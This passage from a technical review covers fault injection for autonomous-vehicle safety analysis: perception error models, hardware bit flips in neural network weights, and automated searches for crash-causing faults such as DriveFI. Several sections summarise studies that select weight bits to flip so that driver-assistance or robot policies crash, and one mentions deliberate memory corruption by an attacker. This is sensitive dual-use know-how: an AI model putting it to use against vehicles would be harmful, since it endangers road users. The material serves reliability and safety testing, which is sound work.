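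Pan and colleagues fitted the model to nine units of time and predicted the number of misses in the tenth. Its average error was lower than a constant-rate model's by 15.3% for images distorted by raindrops, 53.5% for noisy images and 34.2% for damaged ones. The constant-rate model is a weak baseline because it ignores the injected faults. They also did not test how the detector's misses affected the car's driving. But *M* is useful to an FMEA team because it connects the camera's row ("sends damaged images") with the perception row one level up ("misses objects").

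### What 18,356 runs at one junction showed

Nascimento and colleagues made by far the largest comparison of error types. Their simulated car has to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights, where five vehicles with right of way arrive from the left at up to 54 km/h. A simple controller predicts when the junction will be free and adjusts the car's speed to cross in a gap. A run ends when the car has crossed, hit something or stopped for good.

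The team ran the simulations on a single laptop, so the method needs little computing power. They kept 8,695 baseline runs and 9,661 runs with an error configured. All runs, including the baseline, had ordinary sensor uncertainty. The 200 error settings combined 20 variants of the six error types with five probabilities (1, 5, 10, 25 and 50%) and the two kinds of persistence.

The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without. With errors configured, the odds were 3.09 times the baseline odds. The regression results imply that the share of runs with a collision rose from about 1.3% to 3.9%. By type:

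| Error | Collision odds relative to baseline | 95% interval | Average change in smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 | −1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 | −1.85 m |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 | −1.72 m |
| Phantom | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 | −1.60 m |
| Delay | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 | −1.11 m |
| Linear drift | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 | −1.52 m |

Linear drift differed from the other faults. It reduced the average smallest distance to another vehicle by 1.52 metres, from 8.62 metres in the baseline, but the rise in collisions was not statistically significant. Nascimento and colleagues interpret this as a hidden loss of safety margin that could cause crashes in tighter situations. However, the interval for the change in collisions ranges from a decrease to almost a tripling, and the estimate rests on only about nine collisions.

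The error may also have done little harm because it multiplied the distance by a factor. A vehicle 100 metres away at 15 m/s reaches the junction in 6.7 seconds. With a factor of 1.5, it appears 150 metres away, and if the controller calculates speed from successive positions, the speed also appears 1.5 times as high, so the predicted arrival time is still 6.7 seconds. A constant offset of 50 metres would have left the calculated speed unchanged and raised the prediction to 10 seconds.

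The distance results, including the one for linear drift, are weak evidence. For permanent errors, the software drew once per run whether the error would occur at all. The five probabilities average 18.2%, so more than four in five of these runs had no error. Even if every run with an error had reduced the smallest distance to zero, the average would have fallen by only 0.182 × 8.62 = 1.57 metres, but the reported fall is 1.73 metres. Either the description of the procedure is incomplete or the baseline runs differed from the others in something besides the injected errors. The fall was also about as large at a probability of 1% (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres).

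The collision results do not have this problem, since the odds at 1% were not significantly different from the baseline. But the error-free runs lower the overall collision rate. Under 5% of all runs in the permanent group ended in a collision. If the error-free runs crashed as often as the baseline, the rate was about a fifth among runs in which a permanent error occurred. The higher figure belongs in the effect column of an FMEA, which describes what happens once the failure mode is present. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the errors actually occurred.

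The variants within each type are more informative than the averages. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 6.09, and hiding or inventing the second multiplied them by 5.00. With the third vehicle, the odds fell to 0.24 times the baseline, although that figure is based on only about three collisions. Rotating the positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while no rotation to the left made a significant difference. This pattern would presumably reverse at a junction with traffic from the other side. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

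### What hand-set rates leave out

The overall figure of 3.09 is an average over probabilities that the team chose. The odds were 0.64 times the baseline at 1%, unchanged at 5%, and 8.53 times the baseline at 50%. Tests at only 1% and 5% would have shown no increase in the odds.

The ranking also assumes that all six types are equally common. A missed object added about five percentage points to the collision rate and a delay about one. If delays occurred more than five times as often as missed objects in a real system, they would cause more crashes. An engineer who copies the ranking into the FMEA as an order of priority would be treating the tester's settings as data on how often each failure occurs.

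Setting errors by hand also determines how long they last. At the highest intermittent rate, a vehicle is missing in half of all cycles, but the chance that it is missing throughout a given 0.4-second period is about 1 in 270 million. A permanent error lasts for the entire approach. The study therefore hardly tested gaps of half a second to a few seconds, which are plausible and dangerous.

Error sizes set by hand are sometimes wrong as well. In the 2020 study, Piazzoni and colleagues shifted a pedestrian's position by random errors with a typical size of up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction, and found little effect on safety. Three years later, with errors fitted to Apollo's camera perception, the position error caused the collisions. The versions of Apollo differed, so the comparison is not exact, but anyone basing an FMEA on the first result would have rated position errors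 as almost harmless.

### Writing a misperception as a failure mode

The failure mode "misses a vehicle" is too vague, because missing a vehicle in one frame and missing it throughout an approach have different effects. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes such failures more exactly. It starts with patterns for single frames, such as FN₂₀, a false negative (a missed object) within 20 metres of the car. A misperception pattern describes a sequence of frames. For example, 30FN₂₀ means that FN₂₀ occurs in at least 30% of the frames. A hazardous misperception pattern pairs such a sequence with a scenario in which it would cause a crash.

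One of their scenarios is a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. Combined with the pattern above, it gives this illustrative row:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Detect oncoming vehicles |
| Failure mode | Misses a vehicle within 20 m in at least 30% of frames |
| Scenario | Waiting to turn left, oncoming vehicle too close to stop |
| Conditions that make it likely | Rain, poorly reflecting paint |
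| Effect | Car turns into the vehicle's path and collides |

As in the collision model of Oboril and colleagues, engineers can calculate the probability of such a crash by multiplication:

P(crash) = P(crash, given scenario and pattern) × P(pattern, given scenario) × P(scenario)

To estimate the first factor, the tester simulates many left turns, injects the pattern at random and counts the crashes. The second factor comes from tests of the real detector, and the third comes from traffic data. If the manufacturer retrains the detector, normally only the second factor needs to be measured again, which suits an FMEA that engineers want to recompute often.

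For the second factor, Salay and colleagues split the scenario by conditions that affect perception but not the car's motion, such as light and weather, and add up the results, weighted by how common each condition is. The condition also determines how errors combine across frames. Suppose the detector misses half of all frames in heavy rain and half of all frames that show dark, poorly reflecting cars, and a crash requires ten misses in a row. In rain, where each frame may fail independently, the probability of a crash is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If the detector misses half of the dark cars in every frame and never misses the rest, the probability is 1 in 2, even though the frame-by-frame test score is the same in both cases.

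The pattern must also include every sequence of errors that could cause the crash. Salay and colleagues suggest simulating random drives to check that each crash contains the pattern, or using an FMEA as evidence. An FMEA that took its failure modes from the same patterns would not be an independent check.

### A detector that errs only where it does no harm

Suppose a detector misses 2% of all pedestrians, but only ones behind a roadside fence who cannot step into the road, so the misses are harmless. A tester who sets the error rate to 2% by hand will also delete pedestrians on crossings, in about 20 of every 1,000 encounters, and most of those runs may end in a collision. The FMEA would then list a severe and fairly common failure that the real car does not have.

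A fitted error model does better if its conditions separate the two situations. A pedestrian on a crossing is in full view and one behind a fence is mostly hidden, so a model that sorts by visibility would not delete the one on the crossing. But someone stepping out between parked cars is also mostly hidden and may be at the same distance and angle. With invented numbers:

| Mostly hidden pedestrians in one zone | In the recordings | Missed | Real miss rate | Fitted miss rate |
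|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the fence | 90 | 45 | 50% | 45% |
| Between parked cars | 10 | 0 | 0% | 45% |

The model reproduces the total of 45 misses in 100 exactly and would pass a check of its error distribution. But it violates the condition of equal errors in equal states, because the fence is not among the salient facts. In simulation, the car fails to detect nearly half of the people who step out between parked cars. If the detector missed all ten people who step out and nobody behind the fence, the fitted rate would be 10% for both groups, and a deadly weakness would look like an occasional error in simulation. Adding "behind a fence" to the conditions repairs the model, but someone must first realize that the fence matters.

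Running the actual detector on recorded scenes and giving its object list to the planner keeps each error in the scene where it occurred. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compares a planner's output for true object lists with its output for the lists that two detectors would report, one that uses little compute and one that is more thorough. On a combined safety measure, it counts only 45 of 1,440 recorded states as affected for the planner PDM-Closed, but the test is open-loop.

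A tester can also identify where an error would matter before considering any detector. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a method that inserts hypothetical objects around the car and marks a position as sensitive if the planned path for the next four seconds moves by more than half a metre. A person behind a continuous fence would probably not change the plan. The method's grid of stationary objects missed some sensitive positions, and it does not represent moving people, such as someone walking towards a gate in the fence.

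For the parked cars, the severity rating from injection can stand, but the occurrence rating has to come from the real detector. Detecting ten pedestrians without a miss is too little evidence for a low occurrence rating, because a detector that misses a quarter of such pedestrians would still detect all ten in about one of every 18 such tests.

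## Faults in network weights and computation

A trained network consists largely of weights, fixed numbers by which the computer multiplies the incoming data. Even if the sensors work and the training went well, the computer can use a wrong number. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or the reverse, and a worn circuit can return a wrong product. A tester can imitate such faults in any network, including an end-to-end one with no object list to falsify. The effect is hard to predict because it depends on which of many millions of bits is wrong and on what the vehicle is doing.

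### One flipped bit

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent *e*, and the other 23 hold a fraction *m* between 0 and 1:

value = ±(1 + *m*) × 2^(*e* − 127)

The weight 0.2 equals 1.6 × 2⁻³, so its exponent *e* is 124. Flipping a single bit changes it as follows:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.19999999 |
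| Sign bit | −0.2 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.4 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁷ |

The highest exponent bit has a value of 128, so flipping it raises *e* from 124 to 252 and multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. A wrong weight produces wrong activations, the intermediate values that a network calculates between input and output. With an input of 0.5, the correct weight adds 0.1 to the next activation. After the lowest-bit flip, the weight adds almost exactly 0.1. After the highest-exponent flip, it adds 3.4 × 10³⁷, making the other terms in the sum negligible.

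A bit flip can also change an intermediate value directly. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces one such flip through a language model running on a graphics processor (GPU). The flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, and the next multiplications carried the error into the model's output.

Computers in cars and robots often store weights as 8-bit integers with a common scale, which limits how much a bit flip can change a weight. If one step is 0.004, the weight 0.2 is stored as the integer 50. Flipping its lowest bit gives 51, or 0.204. Flipping its sign bit gives −78, or −0.312. This change of 128 steps, or 0.512, is the largest a single flip can cause.

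### How long the error lasts

Weights stay in memory while the network runs, so a flipped weight bit affects every frame until the software reloads the weights. A flip during a calculation spoils one result, and the next frame starts again from a new image. (A network that carries information over from earlier frames can prolong the error, and a permanently defective circuit repeats it even after a reload.)

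A small persistent error can therefore be worse than a large brief one. Suppose a car at 50 km/h runs its network 20 times a second. If a calculation fault sends the car 10 degrees off course for one frame, it moves about 12 centimetres sideways, and less in reality because a car cannot turn that quickly. If a weight fault keeps it 1 degree off course and nothing corrects the drift, it moves 0.8 metres sideways, the margin in the Twizy study, in 3.3 seconds.

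Memory is also easier to protect than calculations. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word, usually 64 bits of data. The common scheme can correct one wrong bit in a word and detect, but not correct, two.

### Masked, crashed or silently wrong

An injected bit flip can have three outcomes. The error may be masked, so the output is the same as in the fault-free "golden" run. The program may crash or hang. Or it may finish normally with a wrong output and no warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

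Chai and colleagues injected bit flips into the instructions of six language models. With one flip per run, 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a wrong output, and with eight flips, 85.6% did. Flips in the lower bits silently changed the output in under 1% of runs, but flips in the highest exponent bit did so in 23.4% of runs for one model family and 24.2% for another. Crashes were common at every bit position, mainly because flips produced illegal memory addresses.

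These percentages do not transfer directly to driving. Chai and colleagues counted any changed word as corruption, whereas a car can tolerate a slightly different steering angle. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which introduced DriveFI, 2,400 random GPU faults caused no safety violation. The distinction between crashes and silent corruption does transfer. A crash leaves the vehicle without new commands, but a simple monitor can detect it, so its FMEA row would have a low detection rating. Silent corruption needs a separate row with a higher detection rating.

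Flipping one random bit is also a crude fault model. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used over three million hours of simulator time to simulate permanent defects in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU. About half of the corrupted values were zero. Fewer than 40% of the remaining bit errors involved a single bit, and the errors affected the low-order bits more often than the exponent. Only 1% of corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", which monitoring software commonly checks for.

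The cause of a fault determines which bits it corrupts. When a chip's voltage is too low, errors tend to occur in the high-order bits of a sum, because those take longest to calculate. Flipping all bits with equal probability does not reproduce this pattern.

### Two flipped bits in a driver-assistance system

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested weight faults in a complete driving loop. They connected OpenPilot to the CARLA simulator and flipped two bits in Supercombo, the network that estimates the lane, the vehicle ahead and the path to follow. Conventional software turns these estimates into steering and acceleration.

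A modern driver-assistance system has over 53 billion pairs of bits that could flip, so Zhao and colleagues first narrowed the search. Using recorded drives, they ranked the weights by how strongly each one influences the accuracy of the predicted path, and kept the top 100. They then tried flipping bits in these weights and kept the flip that moved the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction, such as forwards (acceleration) or to the left. They repeated the search to find the next bit. Most of the bits they found were exponent or sign bits.

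Safety rules determined when the bit flip occurred. An acceleration fault started when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead with a short time gap, for example under 2.5 seconds. A steering fault started when the car was near the edge of its lane at speed. For comparison, other runs started the fault at a random time between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive.

The car began each one-minute drive at 35 mph (56 km/h), 50 metres behind another vehicle. In the four scenarios, the car followed that vehicle round a curve, the vehicle slowed down, the vehicle stopped, or another car cut in. Running each scenario 20 times with each of five types of fault gave 400 runs.

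| Bits flipped | Time of the flip | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden runs) | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two in random weights | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Two in the 20 top-ranked weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Two found by the search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Two in random weights | Chosen by rule | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
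| Two in the 20 top-ranked weights | Chosen by rule | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Two found by the search | Chosen by rule | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Runs with random bit flips were almost indistinguishable from fault-free runs, while selected flips caused a collision in 85.5% of runs. The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing, since flipping the selected bits at a random time still caused a collision in 80.5% of runs. However, Zhao and colleagues drew the random times only from a period in which the car was moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead.

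The effect also depended on the type of fault. Flips chosen to cause acceleration caused forward collisions in 43.75% of runs and side collisions in none. Flips chosen to steer right took the car out of its lane in every run, within 1.3 seconds on average, and 87.5% of these runs ended in a side collision. The human driver who is supposed to supervise OpenPilot might prevent some of these crashes, but 1.3 seconds leaves very little time to take over.

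Zhao and colleagues report 29.56 times as many hazards as the best baseline. This figure is the sum of the two hazard rates, 118.25%, divided by the baseline's 4%. A run is counted twice in the sum if the car both followed too closely and left its lane. A quarter of the baseline's 4% also occurs without any fault.

A more serious weakness is that the baselines flip only sign bits, whereas the search could also flip exponent bits, which can change a weight far more. An accidental flip can hit any bit. In a 32-bit weight, it has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit, so about 6% of random pairs of flips would include at least one such bit. The harmless random runs may therefore understate the danger of real accidental flips, and the comparison mixes the effect of a better search with the effect of flipping more damaging bits.

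Zhao and colleagues flip two bits because common error-correcting memory corrects only one wrong bit per word. The memory still detects two wrong bits in the same word, so the computer would be alerted to the error. If the bits are in different words, the memory corrects both. The search does not seem to require that the two bits share a word, so many of the tested faults would have no effect in a car with such memory.

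The team repeated part of the test on OpenPilot 0.10.3, a newer version with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. Selected bit flips aimed at acceleration caused forward collisions in 27.5% of runs in two scenarios. The newer version is therefore also vulnerable, although the rate is only a rough estimate because each condition had 40 runs.

### Planners and controllers

In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied momentary calculation errors. Lowering a chip's voltage to save battery power makes these errors more common. They assumed that error-correcting memory keeps the stored weights intact, so they flipped bits only in the results of calculations.

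Xie and colleagues mainly tested JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. Its planner, a language model, divides a task such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks. Its controller, a smaller network, then chooses an action at every step, often for hundreds of steps per subtask. The researchers ran each trial at least 100 times and measured how often the agent finished its task.

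The planner's success rate collapsed when about 2 in every 100 million bits were wrong. The controller tolerated errors in up to about 1 in 10,000 bits, a rate 5,000 times higher. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how often each network runs. The planner runs once and its output guides many steps, so one bad instruction can keep the agent doing useless work for a long time. The agent only calls the planner again if a subtask is still unfinished after 600 steps. The controller can correct a bad action at the next step, and often more than one action is acceptable.

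The planner's internal structure also makes it fragile. Language models rescale the values in each layer by their average and spread, and a few of these values are normally much larger than the rest. In one example, a single error moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93, which distorted the whole layer. In the controller, the spread moved only from 7.05 to 7.21. The planner's size probably contributes too, because one planner call needs about 52 times as much arithmetic as one controller call, which leaves more places for an error to occur.

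The effect of an error also depended on the stage of the task. While the agent was looking for a tree, errors made it wander a little. Once it was chopping, it had to strike the same block repeatedly, and an error could ruin the sequence. A robot's FMEA row should therefore name the stage of the task, just as a car's row names the manoeuvre. The severity rating can't come from this experiment, because failing a Minecraft task can't injure anyone.

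Xie and colleagues propose setting any result outside the normal range to zero, which removes the largest errors. This suits low-voltage faults, which tend to hit high-order bits. It would do little against the permanent defects that Tung and colleagues simulated, where half of the corrupted values were already zero.

The ranking was reversed on Yuan and Kurdahi's test bench, where bit flips in the modular driving stack did the most harm in the control module. Each test flipped one, three or five bits in processor registers. Control faults were particularly harmful in sharp bends, and planning faults during overtaking. The Minecraft controller is a learned network with many acceptable actions, whereas the driving controller is a conventional formula. Its output goes straight to the steering and pedals, and its running sum of past errors might preserve a corrupted value.

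The bench tests also injected the same number of faults into each module, but the perception network probably does most of the arithmetic, so random hardware faults would hit it more often.

### Average and worst case in an FMEA row

Robot policies show the same gap between random and selected faults. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, flipped bits in the 8-bit weights of a policy that controls a simulated robot arm. The policy completed about as many tasks after 300 random flips as before, but three selected flips cut its success rate from 88% to 0% in 50 trials. A different policy on a real arm succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with intact weights, 16 with 100 random changes and none with 100 selected changes.

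"Weight corrupted, robot fails its task" and "weight corrupted, no effect" are therefore both correct descriptions of the same failure mode. The FMEA row has to state which of them it reports:

| | Random flips | Selected flips |
|---|---|---|
| Question the test settles | What usually happens after an accidental flip? | How bad can a flip be? |
| Result for the car | No collisions | Collisions in 85.5% of runs |
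| Use in the FMEA | Estimating how often a flip does harm | Severity rating |
| Main error to avoid | Treating a rare disaster as impossible | Treating 85.5% as the probability of a crash |

In a hypothetical case, uncorrected double flips hit the weights once in 10 million hours, and one pair in 1,000 is as harmful as the selected ones. The collision rate is then 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³ × 0.855, or about 8.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. An engineer who applied the 85.5% to every double flip would get 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is a thousand times too high. An engineer who relied on 400 random injections would probably estimate a rate of zero, because there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them would hit a harmful pair.

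An FMEA should list radiation and deliberate memory corruption in separate rows. Radiation may be too unlikely to flip the worst pair of bits for that to count as a credible consequence. An attacker who deliberately corrupts the memory, as Gao and colleagues assume, can pick those bits, so no failure rate applies, and this cause also belongs in a security analysis. Both rows should include whether the memory corrects errors.

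### Why network accuracy does not predict driving failures

Measuring how far a fault changes the network's output would take much less computation than simulating a drive after every bit flip. Huang and Liu (2023), in *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving*, compared the two methods. They flipped random bits in the inputs, weights and intermediate values of an end-to-end driving network and ran 100 missions in CARLA, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather.

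As the fault rate rose, the average error in the network's steering, throttle and brake commands grew gradually. At low fault rates, this error was almost the same in every mission. The share of successful missions and the distance driven before a failure changed much more sharply and varied widely from mission to mission, so even a very low fault rate could end a drive. The results are preliminary. Huang and Liu also tried to simulate the chip in detail, but the experiment had not finished after more than a week.

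An accuracy score counts all errors equally, even though their consequences differ. Huang and Liu point out that reading a red light as green and reading a green light as red each count as one mistake, but only the first sends the car into crossing traffic. An average also leaves out the direction of errors. As with the gyroscope, errors that alternate between left and right mostly cancel, while a constant error of the same size takes the car out of its lane.

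Whether errors build up also depends on how the system turns its outputs into motion. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robot policy that outputs absolute target positions completed 96.8% of its tasks with calibration faults and 97.6% without them. The faults probably had little effect because each new target lets the arm correct any remaining error, whereas a policy that commands small steps from the current position can accumulate errors. The same may hold for weight faults, though a corrupted network could also keep choosing the wrong target.

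Gao and colleagues attribute the total failure of their simulated robot to modest errors that accumulate over about 200 steps. The average error per step was 0.105, more than half the average size of the policy's normal commands (0.169), so "modest" understates it. Even so, it took a closed-loop run to show that the success rate would fall to zero, because nobody could have worked that out from the average error alone.

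## Choosing the scenario and the moment of injection

A fault that lasts a fraction of a second does harm only if it occurs when the car has little room to spare, and such moments make up a small part of any drive. A tester who picks faults and times at random therefore uses nearly all the computing time on runs in which nothing happens. The OpenPilot bit-flip tests used simple rules to time the fault, but an engineer can write such rules only for dangers already known. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2019 paper by a team from the University of Illinois and NVIDIA, presents DriveFI, a tool that searches for the dangerous moments automatically.

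### What random faults did

The team tested DriveAV, NVIDIA's driving software, in three motorway scenarios and Baidu's Apollo in three urban ones. A run counted as hazardous if the car came within one metre of an obstacle in its path or strayed 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. Neither happened in any of the 50 golden runs for each scenario.

The injector put all 2,400 random processor faults into DriveAV, each time flipping one or two bits in the result of a randomly chosen GPU instruction. About 1.9% of the runs (about 46) produced a wrong steering, throttle or brake command, and none of these led to a hazard. Another 7.35% crashed or hung the software, and for these the team relied on the backup systems it expects a real car to have.

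The team gives three reasons why the wrong commands did no harm. The software calculates new commands many times a second, so if one is wrong, a correct one soon replaces it. Sensor fusion and the controller smooth out sudden jumps. In most frames, the car also has room for a mistake.

A second injector overwrote the outputs of whole software modules. Each of its 41 fault types set one output to an extreme value, such as full throttle or "no obstacle", or doubled or halved it if the output had no natural limit, as with speed, because the software might notice a larger change. Random faults that lasted a single frame never caused a hazard either. A few caused hazards when the same fault persisted for 10 to 100 frames. In one DriveAV run, the throttle was wrong for 30 frames, and the car sped up and then braked to lose the extra speed. In an Apollo run with full throttle for 30 frames, the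 fault came too late in the drive for the car to stop.

### Safety potential and critical faults

To find the moments when a single wrong frame is enough, DriveFI needs a measure of how much room the car has. The safety potential is

safety potential = safe distance − stopping distance

The safe distance is how far the car can travel without hitting anything. The stopping distance is how far it travels before stopping if it brakes as hard as is comfortable and holds its steering angle. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 16 metres, so if a parked car is 40 metres ahead, the potential is 24 metres. DriveFI calculates the potential both along and across the lane, and treats the lane boundaries as obstacles.

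A critical fault is one for which

safety potential without the fault > 0, and predicted safety potential with the fault ≤ 0

The first condition excludes moments that were already dangerous. It can also exclude ordinary ones, depending on how the software obtains the safe distance. The team defines this as the distance the car can travel without a collision, but also describes it as the distance to the nearest object. The two distances are the same if that object is a parked car. But if it is a vehicle 50 metres ahead on a motorway and both cars are travelling at 120 km/h, the second definition gives a potential of about −43 metres, although nobody is in danger as long as both keep their speed. The search would then skip every such frame, because it would already count as unsafe before any fault was injected.

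### Predicting the next state

Simulating every fault in every frame would take far too long, so DriveFI predicts the results with a Bayesian network. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable's value depends on the variables that point to it. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software. The objects the car perceives influence the raw commands, which influence the smoothed commands, which influence the car's speed and heading in the next frame. The network covers three consecutive frames.

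Each variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it. The team estimated the weights from fault-free drives and drives with random faults. It needed the faulty drives because some variables hardly change in normal driving, and a network can't learn the effects of changes that aren't in its data.

The search then works through the log of a golden run. For each frame and each fault type, DriveFI

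1. sets the chosen variable to its faulty value and deletes the arrows that lead into it;
2. calculates the most likely speed, heading and steering angle in the next frame;
3. works out the stopping distance from there and subtracts it from the safe distance;
4. adds the fault to a list if the result is zero or less and the golden run was safe.

Finally, the team simulates each fault on the list to see whether it really causes a hazard.

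Deleting the arrows into the faulted variable makes the first step an intervention, written do(*f*) for a fault *f*. In normal driving, the planner rarely sets the throttle to 0.6 unless the road is clear, so looking only at frames with that value would make strong acceleration seem safe. With the arrows into the throttle deleted, the network no longer infers a clear road from the throttle value. The car ahead stays where it was in the golden run, and the fault changes only what the throttle affects.

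The network predicts only one frame ahead, assumes that effects are linear, and does not model skidding. It could therefore miss effects that take longer to develop, such as Apollo's trouble with a pedestrian it repeatedly loses track of.

### A car cuts in

The team illustrates the search with a car accelerating on a motorway at 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h). A human driver starts to change into its lane, and the safety potential falls from 20 metres to 2. At that instant the injector raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, the potential drops below zero, and the car crashes.

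The team does not say how hard the car can brake. At a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 93.5 metres, and the table shows how much extra speed would use up the potential before and after the cut-in. The last row assumes that the wrong throttle adds 2 m/s².

| | Before the cut-in | After the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Safety potential | 20 m | 2 m |
| Extra speed that uses it up | 3.4 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
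| Time needed to gain that speed | 1.7 s | 0.18 s |

The same fault becomes critical almost ten times sooner after the cut-in. But at the 30 commands a second assumed in the example, 0.18 seconds covers more than five commands. To use up 2 metres in a single frame, the car would have to accelerate at more than 10 m/s², which is about the limit for tyres. So either the throttle stayed wrong for several frames, or the car braked much more gently than assumed here.

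A negative potential does not make a crash certain either, because the stopping distance is calculated for comfortable braking. An emergency stop at 9 m/s² would take about 64 metres, and the car still has 95 metres.

### What the search cost

Each urban scenario has 2,400 frames, so the 41 fault types give 98,400 possible single faults. At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all would take

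98,400 × 9 min = 14,760 h = 615 days

The main text also gives 272 days for the same search, with no explanation of the difference. DriveFI found 561 critical faults in under four hours. The team reports a speed-up of 3,690, which is 14,760 hours divided by 4.

That figure excludes the time needed to check the predictions. Simulating the 561 predicted faults took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82%) proved hazardous. Exhaustive simulation needs no separate check, so the comparable ratio is 14,760 hours to 58, or about 250.

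The ratio needs two further corrections. The 561 faults come from all three urban scenarios, whereas the 615 days cover only one, so the ratio should be three times higher, about 760. The network also needed training runs, which lower the ratio. The team injected each of the 41 fault types into 20 to 50 randomly chosen frames, which at nine minutes a run adds 120 to 310 hours. With both corrections, the search was between 120 and 250 times faster than trying everything. Some of the training would have to be repeated whenever the manufacturer changes the driving software, because the network describes the old version.

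DriveFI raised 101 false alarms and may well have missed critical faults too, but nobody ran the exhaustive search that would show how many. More than half of the fault types (56%) never appeared on its list, including a wrong object class from the camera alone. Sensor fusion may mask these faults, but DriveFI would also leave them out if its network described their effects badly.

### The random baseline

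The team contrasts the 561 mined faults with about 5,000 random injection experiments, run over several weeks, that produced no hazard. Nearly half of those experiments injected processor faults, which make a poor comparison. They ran on NVIDIA's software on motorways, because the GPU injector did not work with Apollo, while the mined faults were all wrong module outputs in Apollo in town. The faults themselves also differ, since a flipped bit rarely turns into a full-throttle command.

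The random single-frame faults in module outputs are a fairer baseline. They used the same 41 types, and on the urban roads the same software, but caused no hazard. This is not very surprising, because hazardous faults may be rare. If the 460 confirmed faults are the only hazardous ones among the 295,200 possible faults, a random injection has a 0.16% chance of causing a hazard, and a tester would need about 640 injections to expect one. The search had a hit rate of 82%, about 530 times higher. If the search missed some hazardous faults, the chance for a random injection is higher than 0.16% and the search's advantage is smaller.

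### An empty lane has no critical faults

The 561 faults fell in 68 of the 7,200 urban frames. They were distributed very unevenly:

| Urban scenario | Critical frames | Critical faults | When they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles only in another lane | 0 | 0 | – |
| Pedestrian in the car's path | 0.88% | 0.20% | The software first registers the pedestrian, or the car starts to brake |
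| Pedestrian, and turns | 1.96% | 0.36% | The same moments, and turns with no vehicle ahead to follow |

In the first scenario, the car had nothing ahead or behind, and one wrong frame could not push it into the next lane. In the turns, the critical faults made the lane markings disappear or corrupted the steering. On a straight road, Apollo tends to follow the vehicle ahead when the markings are missing, so the same fault had no effect there. Of the confirmed hazards, 95% were collisions involving a pedestrian and 5% were lane departures.

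An FMEA team that tested only in the first scenario would record "no effect" for every single-frame fault. DriveFI finds the worst moment within a scenario, but people still choose the scenario, and that choice can hide a type of harm. None of the six scenarios had a vehicle behind the car, so a false full-braking command could never cause a rear-end collision, no matter when the search injected it.

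Some methods search over scenarios instead of faults. *Machine Learning-based Fault Injection for Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, by Oakes, Moradi and colleagues, describes one that doubles the car's initial speed or blocks its lanes with surrounding vehicles.

### Agents that learn to cause a crash

DriveFI could list its faults in advance because each one sets a single value in a single frame. Faults that can start at any time, take any value or keep changing have too many forms to list, but reinforcement learning can search among them. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a score (the reward), and gradually learns which actions score well. For fault injection, the engineer sets higher rewards for more dangerous outcomes.

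Oakes and colleagues used this method on an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed but slows down behind other vehicles. The fault held the car's speed reading at a fixed value. The agent chose the value and the moment of injection, and its reward rose with the car's speed and fell with the elapsed time and the distance to the vehicle ahead. In the scenario, a car pulled out into the lane to overtake. The agent found several dangerous combinations in about 13.5 minutes. The team then replayed them in CARLA on a dry road, a wet road and a wet road at night.

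A script suggested an integrity level from each recorded run. It took severity from the force of the collision and how long the force lasted (e.g. 30 times gravity for 0.3 seconds gives S3), and controllability from the car's acceleration and the time gap to the vehicle ahead (a gap under half a second gives C3). All three roads came out as QM without the fault and D with it. A complete run, from inserting the fault to the suggested level, took about 20 minutes.

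Because ISO 26262 takes the highest level among a function's hazards, a search for the worst case suits severity and controllability. The exposure rating is harder to justify. Oakes and colleagues set it to E4 for every road because driving on such roads is common. But the agent chose a moment when another car was pulling in, so exposure should describe how often that happens. If it happens in less than 10% of driving time, the class is E3 and the level falls to C. Oakes and colleagues offer the levels only as suggestions, and warn that the agent may miss the worst case, or find nothing if the reward is badly designed.

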